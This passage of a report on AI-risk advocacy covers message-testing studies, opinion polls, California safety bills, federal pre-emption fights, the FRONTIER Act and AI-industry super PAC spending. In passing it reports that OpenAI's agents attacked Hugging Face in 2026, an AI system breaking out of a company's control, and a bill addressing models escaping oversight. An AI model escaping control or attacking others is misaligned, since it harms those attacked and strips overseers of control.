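- People avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, a branch of social psychology, they respond to such reminders by defending their self-esteem and the views they already hold. Trippenbach and colleagues expect most people to notice a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and then dismiss it.
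- People underestimate exponential growth, even when they are highly educated and know about the bias. A scenario in which AI improves itself faster and faster therefore seems unrealistic to them.
- People engage more with information that they can relate to their own lives. Nobody has experienced an AI takeover, and most people know the idea only from films such as *The Matrix*.

Psychologists have good evidence for each of these tendencies in other settings, but Trippenbach and colleagues apply them to AI by analogy. In a footnote, they discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected both public opinion and policy although its subject was mass death. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War, so the danger was close to their own experience. That answer is reasonable, but it relies only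 on the third barrier, and the film should still have failed if fear of death by itself made people reject a message.

Trippenbach and colleagues also cite online search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the CAIS statement and FLI's pause letter. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose during heavy news coverage of chatbots and suicide, including the case of the teenager Adam Raine. The researchers attribute the rise partly to the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can think of an example.

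Seismic's June 2025 survey measured what people already care about, with about 2,000 respondents in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Some 60% were concerned about AI's effect on human relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried about their children forming a romantic relationship with an AI. But respondents ranked AI well below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that most people see AI as one part of an economy and a political system that already treat them badly, rather than as a separate issue. Women and people on low incomes are the most worried.

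### How Americans ranked eighteen messages

Trippenbach and colleagues then tested messages directly, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the 18 messages, and the participant picked the most and the least compelling. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times in total. The method is called maximum difference scaling, and in its simplest form the score is

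(times picked as best − times picked as worst) ÷ times shown.

In a made-up example, a message that people picked as best 700 times and as worst 1,400 times out of 3,500 would score −0.2. A message scores zero if people pick it as best and worst equally often.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest participants. This matters to AI-risk organisations because a terrorist using AI to make such a weapon is also a catastrophic risk, and people seem to find it easier to take seriously than a machine that escapes control.

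The method forces people to choose, which stops them from calling every message important, but it can only rank messages against one another. It could produce the same ranking whether all six themes would persuade people to act or none would. The question was also a little unclear. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they describe the choice as being about which message was most compelling, and someone can find a message compelling without acting on it.

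In their own focus groups, participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So the theme that did best in the test may be a poor one for getting people to write to a legislator.

Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of one could also change the theme's result. A message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real did so badly that it pulled down the average for the mental-health theme, which would otherwise have been zero. The existential-risk messages may have been poor examples too, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than writing style. An earlier experiment, *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, suggested that a vivid story raises concern about AI, particularly when it presents the risk in human terms. These results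 leave open whether people reject extinction as a subject or only the abstract way campaigners usually describe it.

### The British trial of eleven arguments

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In March 2026 it ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI and then said what they were willing to do. The 11 arguments included environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction. Environmental harm did best, job losses ranked much lower and extinction came last, according to the lab's own brief account in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026).

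The scores are available only second-hand, from *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur new to AI safety. On the lab's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

Extinction's score of 14 probably means that the extinction argument had about a seventh of the effect of the environmental one. The essay doesn't explain how the lab built the index, but the strongest argument scores exactly 100, so the lab probably expressed the others relative to it. Zero most likely means no effect, because extinction would have scored 0 if the lab had set the weakest argument to zero. The index doesn't show what share of people each argument made willing to act. On this reading,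 if the environmental argument made an extra 10% of people willing to act, the extinction argument did so for 1.4%. If the environmental argument moved only 2%, extinction moved about 0.3%, and the practical difference between them would be small.

Chance could also explain some of the ranking. If each participant read one argument, about 315 people read each. With a quarter of people signing, two groups of that size could differ by nearly seven percentage points by chance alone. The gap between 100 and 14 is less likely to be due to chance than one between two arguments in the middle, but the second-hand figures have no margins of error.

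Social Change Lab also reports that anger correlated more strongly with willingness to act than fear or anxiety did. The lab controlled which arguments people read but not how angry they became, so people who were already ready to protest may just get angry more easily. The lab had expected anger to matter, and in an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025) it listed grievances as the first of five ingredients of a successful movement.

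The lab's recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, according to its proposal on Manifund, a website where projects ask for donations. That fund has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI, and the article that announced the trial's results used them to urge climate campaigners and donors to take up data centres. However, the lab registered the trial in advance and had pitched the research as a way to help AI safety campaigners. There is no particular reason to doubt the ranking, but an independent group should repeat the trial before campaigners rebuild their strategy around it.

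The results of the two message tests agree on extinction but on little else. Seismic's American participants put jobs first, while in the British trial jobs came well behind the environment. Seismic didn't test environmental harm, and the British trial left out children's relationships with chatbots, which might have scored far higher than harm to relationships in general. The tests also differed in country and method. A campaigner could reasonably conclude that some concrete harms move the average person more than extinction does, but can't yet tell which ones.

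### The gap between acting and supporting a ban

Support for regulation is already high. *UK Compass*, a report that draws on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 UK adults, found that the British public overwhelmingly favours more active regulation of AI. In the poll that FLI released with its 2025 petition, most Americans opposed developing superintelligence before scientists consider it safe, a position closer to what AI-risk organisations want. Neither message test measures this kind of support.

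| Study | Participants | What the researchers recorded | Type of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 people in the US and Britain | Worry about catastrophe and about immediate harms, after reading headlines | Concern |
| Seismic survey, June 2025 | About 10,000 people in five countries | Worry about jobs, relationships and other effects of AI | Concern |
| Message test by Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | The most and least compelling of 18 messages | Stated willingness to act |
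| Social Change Lab trial | 3,467 British adults | An index of willingness, and signatures on a petition for AI regulation | Willingness and one easy action |
| *UK Compass* | 2,774 UK adults | Views on how actively to regulate AI | Support for regulation in general |
| FLI poll, 2025 | American adults | Agreement that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is safe | Support for the groups' own demand |

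Signing the petition in the British trial is the only real action in the table. The petition called for AI regulation, which could mean anything from water limits for data centres to a treaty against superintelligence. Signing also takes much less effort when a researcher has just put the petition on the screen than it does in ordinary life.

For evidence outside the survey, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares the 300 or so people at PauseAI's London march with the more than 1,800 who signed a petition in a small Pennsylvania town and stopped a data centre. But marching is much harder than signing a petition, and far more people have signed FLI's petition against superintelligence than signed the Pennsylvania one. The American campaign against data centres is better evidence. More than 500 organisations have joined one coalition against them, and residents of Seattle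 sent over 96,000 emails to their city council before it adopted a moratorium, according to Waging Nonviolence. ControlAI's supporters took far longer to send about twice as many messages, which were spread over politicians in several countries.

The average person's response may still be the wrong thing for a small group to measure. Suppose one message makes a tenth of the public slightly more willing to sign something, and another doesn't move most people but persuades one person in a thousand to volunteer every week. A trial with 3,467 participants would easily detect the first effect, but it would include only three or four of the future volunteers, even if every participant read the second message. PauseAI wants recruits who will win over others, so it might sensibly choose the second message. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that early warnings of mortal danger moved them and others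 in AI safety to act, and they call such people unusual. In a country of 70 million, one person in a thousand would be 70,000 people, seven times the number of volunteers PauseAI UK hopes for.

All of these studies also concern the general public. They provide little evidence about politicians who can question ControlAI's staff at length, and many of those politicians have signed a statement containing the word "extinction". A group could therefore use one message to lobby politicians and another to mobilise the public without contradicting the evidence, provided that journalists and politicians don't see the difference as dishonest.

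### Whether fear of losing control has faded

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* attributes to the Seismic Foundation the finding that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while campaigners were talking about the danger more than ever. If this were true, it would suggest that years of warnings had backfired.

The claim doesn't fit with what Seismic's own staff have written. Trippenbach and colleagues state that concern about loss of control has held steady at around 60% in various polls, and they cite Seismic's report on the same five-country survey as one source. Both figures could be correct if they come from different questions. For instance, about 60% might say they are concerned when asked directly about loss of control, while 36% pick it from a list of worries or choose the strongest answer on a scale.

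The comparison over time also presumably relies on two different surveys, because Seismic carried out its fieldwork in June 2025 and the 67% dates from two years earlier. The earlier survey may have used other wording or covered other countries. The essay doesn't give the wording of either question, so readers can't tell whether concern fell or the question changed, and campaigners shouldn't rely on the claim.

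Other polls show how much the wording matters. Rethink Priorities' *British public perception of existential risks* (2024) asked people to name, unprompted, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. An estimated 9% of British adults named AI, compared with 58% who named climate change and 42% who named nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, a YouGov poll for Yahoo News asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. In that poll, 53% called it somewhat or very likely, and 63% said the same of humans losing control of AI.

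The countries and dates differ, but the type of question probably explains most of the gap between 9% and 53%. Many people will agree that AI could destroy humanity when someone suggests it, but few think of it themselves. The YouGov result is also hard to reconcile with Trippenbach and colleagues' statement that the public considers catastrophe from AI unlikely. The main obstacle may be that people rarely think about the danger, rather than that they doubt it. People can apparently believe that AI may kill them and still use it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), which discusses the poll, notes that 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

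### Whether one worry leads to another

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public pressure over everyday harms, such as those to jobs and children, will push AI up the list of political issues and create demand for laws that also reduce the larger risks. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives a British precedent. After the teenager Molly Russell died, her father campaigned about the harmful posts that Instagram had shown her. The Online Safety Act that followed went well beyond her case, imposing duties on platforms and letting a regulator add new rules. Much of what AI-risk organisations want, such as testing models before release and reporting incidents, would also help against more ordinary harms.

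This plan can work in two ways, and the evidence for both is weak. In the first, people who join because of one harm come to care about extinction. PauseAI once expected this but gave up on it as a way to recruit. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi show that the same person can hold both worries, but not that one worry leads to the other. To test that properly, researchers would have to recruit some people with a message about jobs or data centres, wait several months, and then see whether they were more willing than a comparison group to sign a petition against superintelligence. Seismic's test lasted only two days. The British trial comes a little closer, because people who had read about water use or surveillance could sign a petition about AI in general, but the second-hand account doesn't give the number of signatures for each argument.

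In the second way, campaigners against a concrete harm win a law that also happens to reduce the risk of extinction, without anyone having to change their mind. Whether this works depends on what they ask for, and data-centre campaigns show both outcomes. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, residents and farmers fought a huge Meta data centre over its electricity demand and the secrecy around it. Meta gave up the project in 2022, and the Netherlands later confined the largest data centres to two sites, as Waging Nonviolence recounts. A rule like that limits how much computing power a country can host for AI, although companies can build elsewhere. During a severe water shortage in Uruguay, campaigners discovered that Google planned to cool a data centre with two million gallons of drinking water a day. Google reduced the project's size, dropped the water cooling and went ahead.

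That was a real victory for the people of Uruguay, but it changed almost nothing for someone who fears superintelligence, because Google could meet the complaint and keep building. Complaints about jobs could be settled in the same way if governments paid for retraining, as could complaints about children if companies kept them off chatbots. Extinction is harder to settle in this way, which is one reason AI-risk organisations keep returning to it even though it does poorly in message tests. The essay acknowledges that the step from a narrow harm to control of the most advanced AI is unproven, and calls it the claim most worth testing.

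### Opinion before and after the incidents of summer 2026

Opinion in Britain was already becoming more negative before the summer. *AI: the growing UK pushback*, by Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, reports on a survey of 2,055 UK adults in mid-June 2026. The share who thought AI had more risks than benefits had risen from 48% in October 2023 to 52%, and 42% deliberately limited their own use of AI, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*. Most did so because of privacy and security, not because they feared for humanity. A rise of four percentage points is small for a period of almost three years in which AI was constantly in the news.

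The survey ended about a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the message tests are older still, so all of them were done before the public had seen an AI system break out of a company's control. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, then put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*. In October 2026, SmarterArticles still relied on the year-old YouGov poll for its claim that most Americans fear extinction.

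The psychology that Trippenbach and colleagues describe supports two opposite predictions about these events. Warnings of extinction should feel less abstract now that people can think of a real loss-of-control incident and a named researcher who gave up his job over the danger. But more reminders of death could also make people more determined to dismiss the warnings. PauseAI's sign-ups surged after the Hugging Face attack, and surged more after Coxon's warning, which was entirely about extinction. These sign-ups are real actions and favour the first prediction, but they came from only a few hundred people worldwide, who may have been worried already and needed only a reminder. Repeating the British trial with the same 11 arguments would show whether the rest of the public has also become more receptive.

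## Alliances over state AI laws in the United States

People who worry about AI for different reasons can still support or oppose the same law. Blocking a law requires less agreement than passing one, because the members of an alliance can each have their own reasons for wanting it to fail. To pass a law, they have to agree on a text that settles who must obey it, what compliance will cost them and who will enforce it. AI-risk organisations in the United States have joined both kinds of alliance. They helped to write safety laws in California, then helped to defend such laws against pre-emption, in which a federal law stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject.

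### Two California bills

In California, an outside organisation can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and campaigning for it. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, had three sponsors. Two, the CAIS Action Fund and Encode, came from the AI-risk field. The third, Economic Security California Action, campaigns for guaranteed income and against corporate monopolies.

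The bill covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. They would also have needed outside audits and a way to shut a model down. The bill also included, for the third sponsor, a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that researchers and start-ups could use without depending on the largest companies.

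More partners joined during the campaign, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and over 100 employees of AI companies. The union had been campaigning mainly on digital copies of performers, which SB 1047 didn't cover. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on digital copies twelve days before he decided on SB 1047, so he could give the union much of what it wanted and still reject the safety bill.

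OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. In August, Wiener removed a proposed new regulator from the bill and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Both houses passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law that selected models by size and cost could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous, and could give the public a false sense of security. A larger coalition behind the bill would not have answered that objection, though the industry's opposition may also have influenced him.

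Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills, while the Secure AI Project, another AI-safety policy group, replaced the CAIS Action Fund as a sponsor. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, follow those plans and report serious safety incidents to the state. It protects whistleblowers and keeps the plan for CalCompute. It has no shutdown requirement, no compulsory audits and no new duty to prevent critical harms.

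The sponsors of SB 53 got it passed by asking for much less. Anthropic endorsed it, and an AI company can comply with it while building the systems that PauseAI and ControlAI want to stop. But similar laws followed in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315), so the AI-risk groups that work through ordinary legislation had laws of their own to lose if Congress overrode the states.

### How the ten-year moratorium failed

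In 2025, before SB 53 had passed, Republicans in Congress tried to override the states by putting a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the One Big Beautiful Bill, the large budget bill that President Trump wanted. A budget bill of this type needs only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes out of 100, so Republicans could in principle have passed the moratorium without any Democratic votes.

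The moratorium on state AI laws was added to the bill so quietly that most of the opposition formed only after the House had passed it, Woolf writes in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure*, from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, records that the group and more than 140 other organisations asked House leaders before the vote to reject the provision. But the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had voted for the bill without knowing that it contained the moratorium, and would otherwise have voted no.

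The most influential opponents in the Senate were Republicans. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders that they supported the budget bill and American dominance in AI, but not a provision that took away states' power to protect their citizens. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had just helped pass a law protecting children and would have had to wait two years for the legislature to meet again. Senators Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson rebelled.

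Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main defender in the Senate, then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws. Steve Bannon and others complained angrily to Blackburn's office, and the deal collapsed. Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether, and the Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025.

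The near-unanimous vote exaggerates how much senators disliked the moratorium. Mark Beall, a lobbyist for the AI Policy Network, told Woolf that everyone realised at about one in the morning that it lacked the votes to pass. By then, Republicans who might have accepted it had little reason to go on record in its favour. The vote does show that the alliance was well suited to blocking. Cruz's offer of a five-year moratorium with an exemption for child safety could have split the alliance, since it might have satisfied some parents' groups but not unions, but the deal failed before most members had to choose.

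### Twenty opponents and their reasons

Before the vote, the Senate Commerce Committee published two lists of quotations from opponents, *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* and *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*. Both begin with criticism of Republicans, so Democratic staff presumably compiled them.

| Opponent | Main objection |
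|---|---|
| National Conference of State Legislatures | Overreach by the federal government, and risks to children's privacy and safety |
| Institute for Family Studies | Loss of laws against pornographic deepfakes, including those of children |
| International Brotherhood of Teamsters | Special treatment for a few companies at workers' expense |
| National Fair Housing Alliance | Consumers used for experiments, with no remedy if AI harms them |
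| Heritage Foundation | Big technology companies' abuses, and the constitutional role of the states |
| American Association for Justice | An end to lawsuits over fraud, discrimination, injury and death involving AI |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | Harm to disabled people from automated decisions on jobs, schooling and healthcare |
| Encode | Deepfake pornography and AI-driven fraud |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | AI is changing too fast for a ten-year freeze with no national policy |

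The reasons are more similar than the titles suggest, because deepfakes, children and states' rights come up repeatedly. But several of these organisations could never have agreed on how states should use the power they were defending. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, is an unlikely partner for the Teamsters on employment law, but the two could defend states' power to regulate AI without discussing that subject.

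None of the 20 quotations mentions extinction or loss of control. Amodei comes closest, saying he believes AI could fundamentally change the world within two years. Encode, the only AI-risk organisation on either list, wrote about harms that the Institute for Family Studies could equally have raised. It also signed a letter on child safety with Common Sense Media, which advises parents about media and technology, and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Allies trying to block a law don't need a common text, so none of them has to drop the subject of extinction. Encode seems to have chosen the arguments most likely to persuade the legislators it was addressing, which fits what message tests have found about concrete harms.

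It is unclear how much AI-risk groups contributed to the result. Beall's organisation and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies both parties for AI safeguards, followed the fight closely. Chris MacKenzie of ARI credited Hawley, who he said had been among the first lawmakers to want to "burn this proposal to the ground". The governors, the attorneys general of 40 states and Bannon had more influence over Republican senators than any group concerned with superintelligence. The AI-risk groups probably helped the alliance, but it might well have won without them. They gained more from the win than most members did, because SB 53 became law three months later and a moratorium could have made it unenforceable.

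### Refusing to trade

The alliance soon had to oppose pre-emption again. By 17 November 2025, House Republican leaders were considering adding it to the annual defence bill, according to Alvarez's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025). Because Congress passes that bill every year, an unpopular clause attached to it can become law. On 19 November a coalition of more than 250 organisations wrote to Congress, as Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) announced. The final text of the bill, published in December, left pre-emption out.

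Such an alliance is vulnerable to deals that offer some members a law they want in exchange for pre-emption. In a separate letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition of whistleblower advocates strongly supported a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers, but refused to accept pre-emption in exchange for it. They reasoned that whistleblower protection would be worth less without the state laws, because employees would have fewer laws whose violation they could report.

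Supporters of federal pre-emption also organised. In January 2026 the free-market group Americans for Prosperity joined other organisations in asking Congress to pre-empt state AI laws temporarily while it worked out a lasting national framework (*Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*, 2026). They argued that a growing mixture of state rules threatened national security. President Trump had already issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 in which he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

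### A draft that offered something in return

AI-risk groups could easily oppose the 2025 moratorium because it offered them nothing. The choice became harder on 4 June 2026, when Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In return, it would have required the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model escapes oversight while in use inside the company. Penalties for violations could have reached $1 million a day.

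The reactions in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) suggest that AI-risk and AI-safety groups still mostly opposed pre-emption. Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, called it a "generational mistake". ARI was already running advertisements against it in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that urges caution about advanced AI, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but still opposed the ban on state rules.

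Other organisations were more willing to compromise. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, published a commentary advising Congress not to pass the draft as written, but said that a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". It noted that Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, which would have replaced state laws with "essentially nothing", and was now willing to replace them with real federal rules.

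On 18 June more than 130 organisations sent the leaders of Congress a letter, organised by Demand Progress, asking them to reject the draft (Demand Progress, *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, 2026). The signers included large unions, Common Cause, Public Citizen, voice actors, songwriters, environmentalists and groups against human trafficking. They conceded that the draft had some worthwhile provisions, including transparency for the largest developers, but said that Congress could pass these at any time and shouldn't have to "buy them" with a ban on state laws (Demand Progress, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

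The signers' central argument concerned the line between developing AI, which the ban would have stopped states from regulating, and deploying it, which states could still have regulated. If a state prohibited AI systems from explaining how to build a biological weapon, the signers said, a company could comply only by training its model differently, so it could argue in court that the state was regulating development. The company might lose, but a state attorney general with a small budget would hesitate to face years of litigation. The ban could therefore protect companies even if they never won a case.

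The signers overstated one step, since a company can also add a filter after training to block dangerous answers. They anticipated this objection and replied that the companies themselves treat filters as a weak last defence. Trahan's office read the ban much more narrowly, as covering two California laws on training data and watermarks, plus the frontier-safety laws. It is uncertain how courts would have read the clause, and much of the signers' objection was to that uncertainty.

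With the example of biological weapons, Demand Progress included catastrophic risks alongside chatbots, hiring and loans, but the Alliance for Secure AI was the only prominent safety group to sign. ControlAI, PauseAI, MIRI, FLI, CAIS, Encode and ARI did not sign. Their absence doesn't mean they liked the draft, as ARI's advertisements show. Some may have preferred to speak for themselves. Groups that want superintelligence banned by treaty or federal law may also care less about the division of power between the states and Congress than a union that has just won a state law does. The pattern would fit Hojnacki's finding that groups with a narrow interest gain little from alliances, but none of these groups has explained why it didn't sign the letter.

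### The FRONTIER Act and the price of a bargain

According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the right committee. They introduced the FRONTIER Act, the bill on catastrophic risk, on 23 July 2026, the week OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, cited the incident in her statement in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Obernolte's office.

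The bill went well beyond SB 53, as Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

- Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit. "Large" means revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years.
- The very largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also have to retain a licensed outside organisation that could see their unredacted records at any time.
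- If those inspectors found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.
- The secretary could then suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model. A provisional order would last 45 days, a final one 90 days, and breaking one could cost $10 million a day.

Groups calling for a pause have wanted a power to suspend development for years, though this one would cover only one model at a time and for short periods. The inspectors' test is much further from these groups' position, because it would treat a developer's precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Someone who thinks the risk is human extinction is unlikely to trust a company, or an inspector it pays, to make that judgment.

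The FRONTIER Act also differed in which state laws it would override. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave alone laws that protect minors, rules for businesses that use AI and laws that apply to everyone. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the bill's targets. Unions and children's groups would therefore keep most of the laws they cared about, while AI-risk organisations that accepted the bill would mostly be giving up their own gains, because AI-safety groups had promoted the laws at risk.

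That helps to explain the warmer reception. In *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he saw flaws. Nathan Calvin of Encode found it "meaningfully better" than the June draft but said important issues remained. Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now described it as the strongest federal bill of its kind to date. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, wanted assurance that state laws would stay in force until the federal replacements were ready, because the new federal office would get 180 days just to write the main rules.

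A politician's office chooses which praise to publish, so these quotations can't show how the whole field felt. It is still significant that none of the nine organisations quoted had signed the June letter. They include research institutes, policy groups and Encode, but no union or consumer organisation. Both the quoted organisations and the letter's signatories could be acting reasonably. Organisations that study frontier models saw strong federal rules for the first time, while those that work on housing or fraud saw Congress accept the principle that it may remove state protections.

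The terms changed again when Democrats won both houses in the November elections. On 19 November, Trahan proposed replacing the clause with "floor preemption", as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported. The federal law would then override only state laws that protect people less than it does. The signers of the June letter had asked for the same thing, a strong federal floor on which states could build. Their refusal to compromise in June therefore looks wiser than it did in July, though the election result is at least part of the reason.

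The new clause may please the blockers but make the bill harder to pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. It puts the Democrats at 56 seats in the new Senate, four short of the 60 that most bills need, and President Trump could veto whatever passes. Industry would have little reason to help, because a federal floor would still leave it with different rules in different states. In early December, a Utah Republican legislator, the head of a technology trade group and a privacy advocate discussed the question on a panel, and none of them expected a comprehensive federal law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

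### Leading the Future and Anthropic's money

Hojnacki found that interest groups are more willing to join alliances when they face strong organised opposition. Since August 2025, AI-risk organisations have faced such opposition from Leading the Future, which favours light federal rules that would replace state laws. It is a network of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), its largest named donors were OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The network reported raising $125 million in the second half of 2025.

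Leading the Future copied a method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC: build a large fund, spend it against candidates who want regulation, and reward friendly ones in both parties. The threat can work even on politicians the network never attacks. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which signed the June letter, said the network had tried to frighten lawmakers out of taking any stand on AI safety or regulating technology companies, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. If that happens, a children's charity and an AI-risk group lose the same lawmakers who might have sponsored their bills, whatever they think of each other's concerns.

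Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in the Manhattan district where Humans First held its church meeting. The group spent $8 million against him. Public First, a rival network that supports stricter regulation, spent $15 million backing him, but he lost the primary in June. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that the defeat mobilised AI-safety supporters. After protests from OpenAI employees, Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million.

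Leading the Future then spent much more cautiously. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from federal records that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. In November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Neither result is strong evidence of influence, because Leading the Future had backed many candidates in safe seats. Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won a seat in Congress with help from Public First.

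Public First gives AI-risk organisations a well-funded ally, but much of the money comes from the AI industry. Amodei gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to Public First Action, an associated non-profit, on condition that it did not use the money for elections. The non-profit can still spend the money on other political work, such as advertisements about a bill. Voters may not distinguish this from election spending, since the organisations share a name and a cause.

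Groups that want transparency laws can accept the gift fairly easily, because Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and wants rules that its competitors would also have to follow. The connections are close, since Carson co-founded Public First and also leads ARI, which lobbied against the June draft. Opponents can now portray ARI's opposition to pre-emption as one AI company's campaign against another, even if it is sincere.

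A more basic problem for PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI is that they want governments to stop Anthropic's core business, and a network that depends on Anthropic's money is unlikely to back a candidate who would do that. NDTV Profit describes both networks as "unabashed promoters of AI". Humans First, which campaigns against AI-company donations, would have to object to Public First's donors as well as to Brockman. Even a candidate who agreed with Humans First could only disown the help, because a super PAC can buy advertisements without the candidate's permission.

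Some groups have tried to compete without taking sides between the companies. Guardrails Alliance, which is critical of AI, spent over $1 million opposing the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez and $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. It has promised to oppose candidates the AI industry supports. It has far less to spend than either of the larger networks, so it can do this in only a few races.

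## The Pro-Human AI Declaration and the broad coalition behind it

In early 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked unions, churches, conservative broadcasters and progressive campaigners to agree on what they wanted from AI and sign a single text. This was harder than opposing pre-emption, for which each group could give its own reasons. FLI published the text, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, on 4 March 2026. Because FLI's main concern is catastrophe, the declaration offers some evidence on whether a broad coalition helps or hurts people who chiefly fear extinction.

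### How FLI brought the signers together

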